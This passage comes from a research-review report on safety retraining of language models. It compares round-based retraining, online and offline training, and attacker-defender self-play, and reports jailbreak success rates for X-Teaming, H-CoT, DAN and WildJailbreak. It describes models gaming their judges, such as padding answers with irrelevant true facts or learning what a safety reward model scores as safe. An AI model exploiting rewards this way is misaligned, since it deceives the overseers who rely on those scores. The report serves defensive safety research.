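$$0.95^{50}+50(0.05)(0.95)^{49}\approx0.28.$$

The refusal rate would probably be lower in everyday use, because these requests look more dangerous than most. But the company is worried about a rise of one percentage point on ordinary questions, which is too small to measure reliably with 50 questions. If the assistant began to refuse 1% of the questions it used to answer, a sample of 50 would contain no new refusals about 60% of the time. The staff need to test both versions on the same set of thousands of ordinary questions.

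Attack success also has to fall by only one request in 128, which could happen by chance. Choosing the best of many trials makes a chance result more likely, just as choosing the worst of 50 clusters does, so the staff should retest the chosen model on questions that weren't used to choose it.

In Qwen's second round, the model followed instructions on 92% of test prompts after full supervised training, compared with 98% for the original, so it failed ReSI's gate. ReSI then trained the rejected model further with reinforcement learning. Its instruction-following score recovered to 96%, within the limit, and the success rate of H-CoT, an attack on a model's safety reasoning, fell from 26% to 4%. A rejected model can therefore be a useful starting point for another attempt.

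### ReSI's results

Zheng and colleagues tested the final models on X-Teaming, an attack method that adapts over several turns of conversation. ReSI hadn't used it to train or choose models. Average attack success across the four models fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. The lowest rate among four leading commercial and open models tested for comparison was 56.69%, for GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Model | Accepted rounds | X-Teaming success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU-Pro | Instructions followed |
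|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2 | 80.5% → 17.0% | 96.0% → 98.8% | 85.7% → 84.9% | 94.5% → 93.2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 2 | 100% → 27.7% | 96.0% → 93.2% | 73.4% → 70.1% | 86.5% → 84.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3 | 98.7% → 37.7% | 96.4% → 98.4% | 87.2% → 86.3% | 95.8% → 93.7% |
| Safin-1 | 1 | 64.8% → 43.4% | 88.4% → 85.6% | 77.1% → 79.4% | 90.1% → 88.3% |

The fall in attack success on X-Teaming is strong evidence that the repairs also work against attacks that were not in the training data. Small differences between runs are unlikely to explain a fall that large. However, only answers with the maximum harm score counted as successful attacks, so the rates leave out answers that gave some prohibited content without fully complying.

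The results on H-CoT are less convincing. The attack's success rate fell from 72–100% to 0–18%, but the same 50 requests had helped choose some of the models. The tests of harmless requests and instruction following also overlap with those in the gate.

Damage appeared in areas that the gate didn't test. Ministral lost about five points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and about three on MMLU-Pro. In AlphaAlign's original experiments, Llama 3.2 3B similarly lost 8.3 points on school mathematics. The company should include factual questions about medicines and household products in its gate, because a test of instruction following won't show whether the assistant has forgotten those facts.

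Zheng and colleagues don't report results on the final tests after each round, or an experiment that puts the same amount of training into a single round, so readers can't tell how much the second and third rounds added. DeepSeek had three accepted rounds and still ended with a higher X-Teaming rate than Qwen or Ministral, which had two, but the models also differed in their starting points and recipes. ReSI stopped for all four models when no candidate in the next round passed the gate. Other attacks or training methods might have led to further progress.

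MAGIC, which trains an attacker and a defender together, matched ReSI's X-Teaming result for Qwen but left the model answering fewer harmless requests, 92.0% compared with 98.8%. MAGIC barely helped on DeepSeek, where attacks still succeeded 97.5% of the time.

The same laboratory used ReSI again for a new version of Safin. *Safin-1.5* (2026) reports that the success rate fell from 64.78% to 32.08% for X-Teaming attacks and from 82% to 14% for H-CoT attacks. But the developers also moved dangerous knowledge into parts of the model that they could remove before release, so these figures don't show how much ReSI contributed. They trained the full model but attacked and tested the version without those parts. The company should likewise attack and test the assistant as users will receive it, including any filters or instructions added before release.

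A repair that passes the gate can also weaken during later training on something else, as safety did in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment. In its work on automating safety training, Anthropic did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The staff should therefore rerun the cleaning-product test after every update to the assistant, including updates unrelated to safety.

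### Fresh failures or a fixed dataset

*Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* allows a more direct comparison between data made for a particular model and a fixed dataset. In its method, Self-MOA, the target model gives several answers to each attack, and two other models score them for safety and helpfulness. Self-MOA builds preference pairs from answers whose scores differ enough. At the end of each stage, it trains the target model on these pairs with a version of DPO that weights safety at 0.99 and helpfulness at 0.01, then attacks the updated model. The four small models went through five to eight stages and became safer than ones trained on PKU-RLHF, a much larger dataset with about 70,000 examples.

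On SALAD-Bench, a larger safety test, Self-MOA's advantage in safety was 12.3%, somewhat less than on the attack datasets. Its models scored 6.75% lower on helpfulness than models trained on PKU-RLHF when tested on the attack datasets, where refusing can be the right answer, but 7.5% higher on SALAD-Bench. On harmless requests the two were almost equally helpful, and both were 4% to 5% less helpful than before safety training, so using data made for the model did not prevent this loss.

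Human raters preferred Self-MOA's models by a smaller margin, 7.9% for safety and 2.7% for helpfulness. Automatic scorers had also supplied the training signal, so part of the larger gain they measured may come from the models learning to produce responses that such scorers score highly. A fairer test of fresh data would compare pairs collected in stages with the same number of pairs generated in a single round of attacks on the original model. A public dataset is still useful to the company for replay and general safety, but examples made from the assistant's own failures should improve the weak region more.

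### Why rounds are not fully online

Both ReSI and Self-MOA attack the updated model before training it again, so their data changes with the model, but only between rounds or stages. In its first round on DeepSeek, ReSI collected the attacks and then made 262 training updates on a fixed dataset. Halfway through those updates, the model may already have resisted many of the attacks and become weak to others that ReSI hadn't collected. Lanchantin and colleagues describe repeated rounds of DPO, with new answers from the previous round's model, as iterative training. They note that it often works better than training on a single fixed set. It still falls short of fully online training, which refreshes the answers before every update.

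In ReSI's reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers as it trains, but the requests still come from attacks on an earlier version. Before training, ReSI keeps only the requests for which some but not all of eight answers earn the reward. As the model improves, it may answer more of these requests correctly every time, and it then learns nothing more from them.

The pauses between rounds also let staff read the new examples, remove faulty ones and reject a damaged model before training continues from it. For an assistant that fails on 2% of questions and can do serious harm when it fails, these checks probably justify training on slightly old data, at least for the first few rounds.

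## Training on the model's own current answers

The staff could train the assistant on its current answers instead of those from an earlier version. They would keep the same questions, have the assistant answer them again as it changes, and have the judge score each new answer. They could also adapt the questions, but keeping them fixed shows the effect of the new answers alone.

### Why a fixed set of answers goes out of date

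Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, put the objectives of the two main training methods side by side. For questions *x* from a dataset *D*, supervised fine-tuning lowers

$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\beta}\left[\log\pi(y\mid x)\right],$$

and reinforcement learning lowers

$$L_{\text{RL}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[A(x,y)\log\pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average, π is the model in training, and π<sub>β</sub> is whoever wrote the supplied answers. The advantage *A* is an answer's score relative to the scores of other answers to the same question. In the first formula, the answers *y* are the supplied ones, and all of them count as correct. In the second, the model writes the answers, and training makes a below-average answer less likely because its advantage is negative.

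Suppose the assistant used to say that bleach can go onto a window with glass cleaner on it, and the staff put that answer in the rejected column of a DPO dataset. After a few hundred updates, the assistant rarely gives that answer. But it may now say that the two are safe to combine if a window is open, and the dataset has no example rejecting that answer. If the assistant gives the new answer 10% of the time and writes eight fresh answers to the question, there is about a 57% chance that at least one will contain the mistake, and the judge can then mark it down.

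Newly sampled answers can miss the model's rare mistakes. If a mistake appears in 1% of answers, only about 8% of groups of eight answers will include it. Sampling also can't supply facts that the model lacks.

### The same data, fixed and online

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether fresh answers help when the prompts, preference data and loss function (a relative of DPO) stay the same. In the offline version, the language model trained directly on labelled pairs of answers. In the online version, a separate preference model learned from those pairs and then compared answers that the language model wrote during training. A larger preference model, with 11 billion parameters, labelled the original pairs and judged the results in place of human raters.

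They compared the results at equal KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how much two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers. For the same amount of change, online training generally produced better answers, and its peak quality was higher on all four datasets. The difference in peak quality was smaller on the harmlessness dataset than on the summarising and helpfulness datasets.

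The online model may do better because it trains on more varied answers. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the answers from an online run and trained a new model on them in random order. This model did little better than one trained on the original pairs, so variety alone couldn't explain the gap. Shuffling the answers only slightly did no harm, which suggests that answers can be slightly old but not very old. On data from Chatbot Arena, however, the fully shuffled answers worked almost as well as fresh ones, and the two worked about equally well with a simpler loss that only trains the model to imitate the better answer in each pair.

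Better answers didn't close the gap either. The starting model barely improved when trained on pairs in which the finished online model, by then very good, wrote both answers. It improved more when at least one answer in each pair was its own. A company that fills its dataset with a stronger model's answers could therefore see little improvement, however good those answers are.

Most of the models in these experiments had only 770 million parameters, and the gap shrank slowly with model size. Later studies of larger models have mostly examined instead what else changes when the model learns the new task, which matters more for a repair.

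### Forgetting less

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts and tried dozens of settings. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill and left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task but lowered scores on the unrelated tests much more, especially after the mathematics training.

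The two methods differ both in who writes the answers and in whether wrong answers count against the model. To separate these, the researchers compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Source of answers | Trains on correct answers only | Also penalises wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 1–0 Reinforce: little forgetting | GRPO: little forgetting |
| Outside sources | Supervised fine-tuning: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |

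GRPO is the common form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with the average of its group. Training on answers the model wrote itself reduced forgetting, even when training only imitated the correct ones. Penalties made little difference to forgetting.

Training on the assistant's own acceptable answers can remove a failure with less change to the model than training on an outside writer's answers. Suppose the assistant answers a question with "rinse first" 60% of the time, "use a different cleaner" 10% of the time, and something dangerous the other 30%. If the staff keep only its acceptable answers, training moves it towards 86% "rinse first" and 14% "use a different cleaner", the same ratio as before. The KL divergence of that target from the original model is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If an outside writer always recommends a different cleaner, the target is 100% for an answer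 the assistant rarely gave, and the divergence is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only the model's own acceptable answers gives the closest possible target to the original model that contains no unacceptable ones.

They also found that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets, accounting for 96% of the variation in a toy image task and 71% in the language-model experiments. In the toy task, they could calculate exactly which labels were closest to the starting model, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. So a fixed dataset can work very well if its answers are close enough to the model's own. Nobody has a way to calculate such a dataset for open-ended advice, so sampling from the model is the practical substitute.

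None of those tests of forgetting measured resistance to harmful requests. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, included two collections of safety prompts among theirs. Their supervised training used correct answers from a model with 70 billion parameters, and their reinforcement learning used GRPO. All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is a slight improvement:

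| Model and new task | Gain, supervised | Loss elsewhere, supervised | Gain, reinforcement | Loss elsewhere, reinforcement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
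| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning improved both models' instruction following more, so it isn't always the weaker method for the new task. A lower learning rate reduced its losses on the other tests, but also its gains. The table averages those losses over all the other tests, so it doesn't show how much of the damage was to safety.

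This result surprised some researchers because the reinforcement learning objective seems likely to make a model lose old skills. Lambert explains that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning correspond to opposite directions of KL divergence, because supervised fine-tuning samples from the target answers and reinforcement learning samples from the model. The reinforcement learning direction tends to concentrate a model on a few good answers. Chen and colleagues simulated both methods with simple bell curves. When a single curve had to cover old and new skills, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than supervised fine-tuning. When the model had one curve for each, reinforcement learning moved the new curve and left the old one nearly intact. They argue that real language models are more like the second case, which is plausible, though a simulation with two curves can't establish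 it.

Their most useful finding for the company is that when the model rewrote its training answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. When the starting model wrote all the answers once, before training, supervised fine-tuning on the correct ones still caused severe forgetting. They tested this on two Qwen models and two tasks. The staff could do the same with their existing tools by having the assistant answer every question, keeping the answers that pass, training on them once, and repeating the process. They could also read a sample of the answers between passes, which is impossible when the answers change at every update.

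The two teams disagree about the cause. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, distance from the starting model did not always predict forgetting. Both teams also worked mainly on tasks where a program can check the answer, whereas household safety advice needs a judge, which makes mistakes.

### Choosing which questions need fresh answers

Writing and scoring new answers to every question is wasteful if the old ones still teach the model something. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, present MetaAPO, which decides question by question:

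1. It measures how well the current model already separates the preferred answer from the rejected one in an existing pair.
2. A very small neural network turns this measurement into a weight *w* between 0 and 1. A high weight means that the old pair is still useful.
3. With probability 1 − *w*, the model writes eight new answers, and a reward model picks the best and the worst as a fresh pair.
4. The model trains on both pairs, with the loss

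$$L=w\,L_{\text{old pair}}+(1-w)\,L_{\text{fresh pair}}.$$

5. Every eight updates, the small network adjusts its weights according to which pairs, old or fresh, the model is separating better.

If *w* is 0.8, for example, the model writes new answers one time in five. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o judging how often its answers beat a reference model's:

| Training | Win rate | Questions given fresh answers |
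|---|---:|---:|
| DPO on the fixed dataset | 18.2% | 0% |
| Online DPO | 43.8% | 100% |
| MetaAPO | 47.5% | 58% |
| MetaAPO, fresh answers for every question | 46.1% | 100% |
| MetaAPO, questions chosen at random | 42.6% | 50% |
| MetaAPO, old and fresh pairs weighted equally | 39.3% | 67% |

MetaAPO needed 42% fewer fresh answers and labels than online DPO and took about half the time. Its improvement in quality is less certain, because with Qwen 2.5 7B it beat online DPO by less than one point on the same test. Yang and colleagues measured general helpfulness, not safety or truthfulness.

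Step 1 also calls for care, because Tang and colleagues found that a model's ability to pick the better answer from a pair is a poor guide to how well it writes. The assistant might separate the old pair about glass cleaner perfectly and still give the open-window answer, and MetaAPO would then probably skip the question. The company could use a method like MetaAPO to save money on replay, but always collect fresh answers in the weak region.

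### A reward for long factual answers

Online training needs a score for every new answer, and long factual answers are hard to score. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen and colleagues at Meta (not the team that studied forgetting), compares fixed and online training on such answers. The team first tried selecting factual questions from real conversations, but the results were noisy. They then had Llama 4 write 7,000 questions, guided by real user prompts and examples of fact-seeking questions. One is about how a credit card's interest is calculated.

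They trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before answering, in three ways:

- **Supervised fine-tuning.** The original model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 questions, and the researchers trained it on the one with the highest share of supported claims according to VeriScore.
- **DPO.** Starting from the supervised version, they trained on 3,700 fixed pairs. Each pair contrasted a more precise answer with a less precise one of similar length, since otherwise the model learned to write much shorter answers.
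- **Online training.** Also starting from the supervised version, the model wrote four new answers to each question during training, and GRPO adjusted it according to their rewards.

For an answer with *T* claims, of which *F* have support, the online reward is

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}].$$

The first part measures precision, the second detail and the third relevance. A language model sets the third part to 1 or 0. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

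The "+1" in the first part mainly affects very short answers. With ordinary precision, one true claim out of one scores 1.0 and nine out of ten score 0.9. With the extra 1, they score 0.50 and 0.82. The effect shrinks as answers get longer. Ten true claims out of ten score 0.91, while 45 out of 50 score 0.88. Adding the detail term with λ = 0.01 raises these scores to 0.93 and 0.92, so the shorter answer still scores higher. With λ = 0.1, the scores are 1.15 and 1.27, so the longer answer scores higher despite its five unsupported claims.

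Each cell below gives the percentage of claims with support, the number of supported claims per answer, and the percentage of answers that GPT-4o preferred to the original model's:

| Test | Original model | Supervised | Supervised + DPO | Supervised + online |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LongFact | 60.0 / 36.8 / – | 75.1 / 26.2 / 55.7 | 79.7 / 32.4 / 47.2 | 79.4 / 37.2 / 65.2 |
| FAVA | 48.3 / 30.7 / – | 62.1 / 18.5 / 49.0 | 70.5 / 26.6 / 33.7 | 70.3 / 30.8 / 51.3 |
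| AlpacaFact | 60.2 / 30.7 / – | 70.1 / 22.9 / 43.1 | 79.2 / 33.9 / 32.5 | 79.7 / 36.9 / 50.4 |
| Biography | 25.9 / 10.3 / – | 36.5 / 8.9 / 56.5 | 46.6 / 12.1 / 48.3 | 47.1 / 14.8 / 59.8 |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2 / 7.8 / – | 26.6 / 7.1 / 54.9 | 50.9 / 16.4 / 30.1 | 54.8 / 20.2 / 47.1 |
| FactBench-Hard | 53.3 / 28.3 / – | 65.1 / 21.3 / 47.0 | 79.7 / 33.0 / 35.0 | 77.1 / 34.3 / 52.8 |
| **Average** | 45.0 / 23.5 / – | 55.9 / 17.5 / 51.0 | 67.8 / 25.7 / 37.8 | 68.1 / 29.0 / 54.4 |

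The online model's headline gain of 23.1 points in precision is relative to the original model. DPO had already gained 22.8 points, so online training added only 0.3, and DPO was ahead on three of the six tests. The online model's main advantages over DPO are that its answers contained 13% more supported claims and that GPT-4o preferred them more often (54.4% compared with 37.8%).

Even that advantage doesn't come entirely from fresh answers. The DPO pairs were chosen for precision alone, while the online reward also included relevance. Chen and colleagues ran several other versions of the online reward, which allow a fairer comparison:

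| Parts of the online reward | Claims with support | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

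With precision as the only reward, online training beat DPO by 1.9 points of precision and 5.7 points of preference. Adding relevance to the reward raised preference by another 10.9 points and lowered precision by 1.6 points. About a third of the gain in preference came from moving online, and the rest from adding relevance. This split is rough because GRPO and DPO differ in more than how recent their training answers are. The main model, in the third row, uses only two of the three parts of the reward, leaving out the detail term.

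The model in the second row of the table, which has the best precision and the worst preference score, had learned to add true statements that didn't answer the question. In an early run, a model was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The company's assistant could exploit such a reward by responding to a question about two cleaners with an accurate history of bleach. Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite problem, because choosing the most precise answers cut the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5.

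The answers in the last row are nearly as precise as the main model's, but each contains 17 unsupported claims on average, compared with about 11 for the main model. Someone who acts on the advice is exposed to all of them, so the company should track the number of unsupported claims as well as their share.

### A reward for saying "I don't know"

None of these rewards gives credit for declining to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple one that does: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. This is equivalent to the scoring rule that states the required confidence, with the threshold set at 50%, so answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

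GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so it can encourage abstaining on one question and discourage it on another. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0. If the assistant writes three wrong answers and one "I don't know", the average is −0.75, so training encourages abstaining. If two answers are right, one is wrong and one abstains, the average is +0.25, and training discourages abstaining. If abstentions also scored −1, the first group would give no training signal because all four answers would have the same score.

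Training on the model's current answers adjusts to which questions it can currently answer, because the model keeps producing new answers. R-Tuning instead labels questions as certain or uncertain once, before training. Wei and colleagues added similar fixed labels to their reward, based on 256 attempts at each question, and the results became slightly worse. They think the labels went out of date as the model learned.

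They also compared DPO on fixed pairs, DPO in rounds with new pairs, and fully online training. The model was Llama 3.1 8B with retrieved documents to consult, and the results are averages over four sets of factual questions. The shares of correct answers and abstentions follow from their truthfulness score, which is the correct share minus the wrong share:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
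|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| DPO, fixed pairs | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% |
| DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% |
| DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| Online (TruthRL) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

The online model and the third-round model gave almost the same share of correct answers, but the online model gave far fewer wrong answers because it abstained more. The fourth round undid much of the progress, so a team working in rounds should keep each version in case it needs to go back to an earlier one.

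Without documents, TruthRL cut the same model's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, but its correct answers also fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%. The reward taught the models when to stop guessing, but it increased correct answers only when they had documents to use. This is another reason for the company to give its assistant the safety sheet.

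### Cost, stability and the judge

Online training can require less scoring than DPO. In Meta's factuality experiment, online training needed scores for about 16,000 answers and DPO for about 40,000. But in online training, the answers have to be scored while the model is training. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so scoring 16,000 answers one after another would take about 22 days. Chen and colleagues cut the time per answer to under five seconds by running many checks in parallel. Their online run used 72 high-end processors, 32 of them for fact-checking, while the DPO training itself used 16.

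Training can also be unstable. Chen and colleagues found that starting with supervised fine-tuning made the online stage steadier and led to better answers. A weak model may not produce any answers worth learning from. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) faced an extreme form of this problem in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* because they used online training during pretraining, when a model first learns from raw text. For each passage, a judge compared the original continuation, a stronger model's rewrite and the model's own attempts. Most of the useful examples came from the originals and rewrites at first, then from the model's own attempts as it improved. When all eight of the assistant's answers to a question are dangerous, the staff could similarly add a correct one written by a person.

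The judge is the larger risk. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model judge with simple rules, the model abstained on almost everything and gave practically no correct answers. The rules probably rejected correct answers that used unexpected wording. If a model is right with probability *p* and the judge rejects a share *a* of its correct answers, the average reward for answering is

$$p(1-a)-\left[1-p(1-a)\right]=2p(1-a)-1.$$

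At *a* = 0.5, this can't be positive even for a model that is always right, so abstaining is never the worse choice.

A judge can also become less accurate during training. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the preference model's accuracy fell as the trained model's answers became less like those the preference model had learned from. In both online and offline training, quality as measured by the larger preference model rose and then fell. The staff therefore can't assume that a rising reward means better advice. They should have people label fresh answers both during and after training, and stop training when the reward and those labels diverge. For the final decision, they need a judge that played no part in the reward. Meta's experiment partly met this requirement by using different models for training and evaluation, but both relied on the same fact-checking method, and no people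 rated the answers.

If the training works, the assistant will eventually answer most of the cleaning-product questions acceptably every time and learn nothing more from them. It may still fail on other questions in the same weak region, so the staff will then need new ones.

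## Training an attacking model and a defending model together

A proposer that keeps training can supply the new questions the assistant will need. Once the assistant reliably warns against mixing bleach and ammonia, the proposer gets no reward for asking about them, so training pushes it towards other products or phrasings that still cause failures. Most research on this is about safety and security, where the proposer is an attacker and the target model is a defender.

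ReSI also attacks each new version of its model, but only between rounds. When both models train at the same time, the attacker's questions keep changing as the defender's answers change.

### Taking turns

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system, built at Meta, in which the two models took turns. Both started as copies of the same 65-billion-parameter model. In each round, the attacker wrote prompts similar to ones that had worked before, and the target model answered them. Two reward models scored the answers, one for safety and one for helpfulness. The attacker then trained on the prompts that produced unsafe answers, and the target model trained on its own answers that scored well on both measures.

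| Unsafe answers | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| To handwritten test prompts | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| To the attacker's new prompts | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

The attacker kept up with the defender for two rounds and then fell behind. Ge and colleagues stopped when only about a tenth of its prompts worked, too few to supply enough training data. They also tried an attack optimised in advance against a fixed model. It caused the most failures in the first round but lost much of its effect once the target model had trained on it.

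The safety reward model that produced these figures had also selected the training data. Human annotators found a smaller improvement on the handwritten prompts, from 17.2% unsafe answers to 8.0%. Before training, the reward model rated more answers unsafe than the annotators did, and after training it rated fewer. The target model had therefore probably learned, in part, to write answers that this reward model scores as safe.

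### What an equilibrium would guarantee

Researchers often describe this kind of training as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker π<sub>A</sub> writes a question *x*, the defender π<sub>D</sub> writes an answer *y*, and a judge gives the pair a reward *r* between −1 and 1. An unsafe answer gets −1, a plain refusal gets 0, and a safe and useful answer gets more. The attacker tries to lower the average reward and the defender tries to raise it:

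$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; not the IMAGINE team) proves that a defender at such an equilibrium answers every question safely. If it answered one question unsafely, the attacker could ask that question every time and bring the defender's average reward down to −1, so at equilibrium the average must already be that low. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by changing its behaviour, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

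The proof is sound for this idealised game, but it promises less than it seems to:

- "Safe" means that the judge didn't mark the answer as unsafe. If the judge passes confident wrong advice about a drain cleaner, the equilibrium can include that advice.
- The guarantee covers only questions that the attacker is able and allowed to write. An attacker that writes only in English can't expose the assistant's failures in Polish.
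- The proof treats the defender as giving one fixed answer to each question. A language model's answers vary, and then only the average reward for each question has to be at least 0. In principle, a defender could meet that condition with unsafe answers half the time, if its other answers all scored 1.
- Training may never reach an equilibrium. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence.

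### One model in both roles

In Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender. Training starts from 26,000 plain requests, half harmful and half harmless. As attacker, the model rewrites half of each kind, disguising the harmful requests while keeping them harmful and making the harmless ones look alarming. As defender, it answers both the rewritten and the untouched requests without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A separate judge model decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

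The defender earns a reward for giving harmless answers, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite reward, so it can also win by getting the defender to refuse a harmless request. This discourages the defender from refusing everything. The attacker earns a further reward for not changing whether a request is harmful.

Liu and colleagues compared self-play, in which the attacker and defender train together, with training an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whatever request it started from. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A fixed defender never learns to resist a successful tactic, so training puts little pressure on the attacker to find another.

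They also trained defenders on fixed prompts, without an attacker. Optionally, they added supervised fine-tuning on answers that the original model had written, to preserve its conversational quality. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 14B. The first three columns show attack success rates, and the last shows how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's:

| Training | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | DAN | Harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
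|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74.2% | 13.1% | 21.7% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4% | 8.3% | 12.2% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Fixed prompts + original answers | 50.5% | 8.4% | 10.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play + original answers | 37.2% | 6.4% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model harder to attack on most tests, but it also caused a few more needless refusals. Adding the original model's answers restored its conversational quality but reversed some of the safety gain, and on DAN it removed the advantage over fixed prompts.

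The comparison probably overstates the benefit of an attacker that adapts. The fixed prompts seem to have been plain requests, since the training set as described contains no disguised ones. Some of the difference may therefore come from training on any disguised requests at all. A fairer control would train the defender on rewrites from an attacker that doesn't improve. Self-play took 44% to 48% longer than training on fixed prompts, roughly matching the 50% more examples it produced.

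### When the attacker shouldn't simply want the opposite

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2026) that a zero-sum game gives the attacker the wrong goal. The defender should answer harmless requests helpfully and harmful ones with safe, related information. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which does neither. An attacker could beat the company's assistant this way without exposing any dangerous advice about cleaning products.

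Their system, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or avoids a harmless one. The attacker gets little reward for gibberish in either case. The attacker and defender are also separate models, because Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is itself unsafe to deploy.

The judge compares two answers at a time instead of scoring each one, and both models learn from these comparisons with a form of online DPO. A rewritten request that changes the meaning of the original can't win a comparison against one that keeps it. Attack success rates on Qwen 2.5 7B fell much further than with Self-RedTeam:

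| Model | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 100.0% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 98.4% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, AdvGame's safety gains came with a much larger drop in the share of harmless requests the model answered, from 98.8% to 69.9%.

These results don't show how much the change of game contributed, because AdvGame also changed the training method and the judge, and had far more computing power. Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 processors (768 processor-hours), while Liu and colleagues' runs took about two to four hours on four processors of the same type (8 to 16 processor-hours). The two teams also used different judges for testing. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam reduced attack success on DAN from 39.0%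 to 22.2% for the same Qwen model, but Paulus and colleagues found no reduction.

Experiments within AdvGame are more informative, because each changes one part of the system:

| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full version | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
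| Prompts and answers come from the newest models | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

AdvGame kept 82% to 99% of its improvement over the original model, depending on the test, when its attacker learned only the required format. Training the attacker fully roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak but made little difference on HarmBench. The judge and the source of the training text mattered more than training the attacker. The full version generates prompts and answers with a moving average of recent versions of each model, which changes more smoothly than the newest version, so text from the newest version isn't always the best training data when both models are changing.

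### Keeping attacks varied

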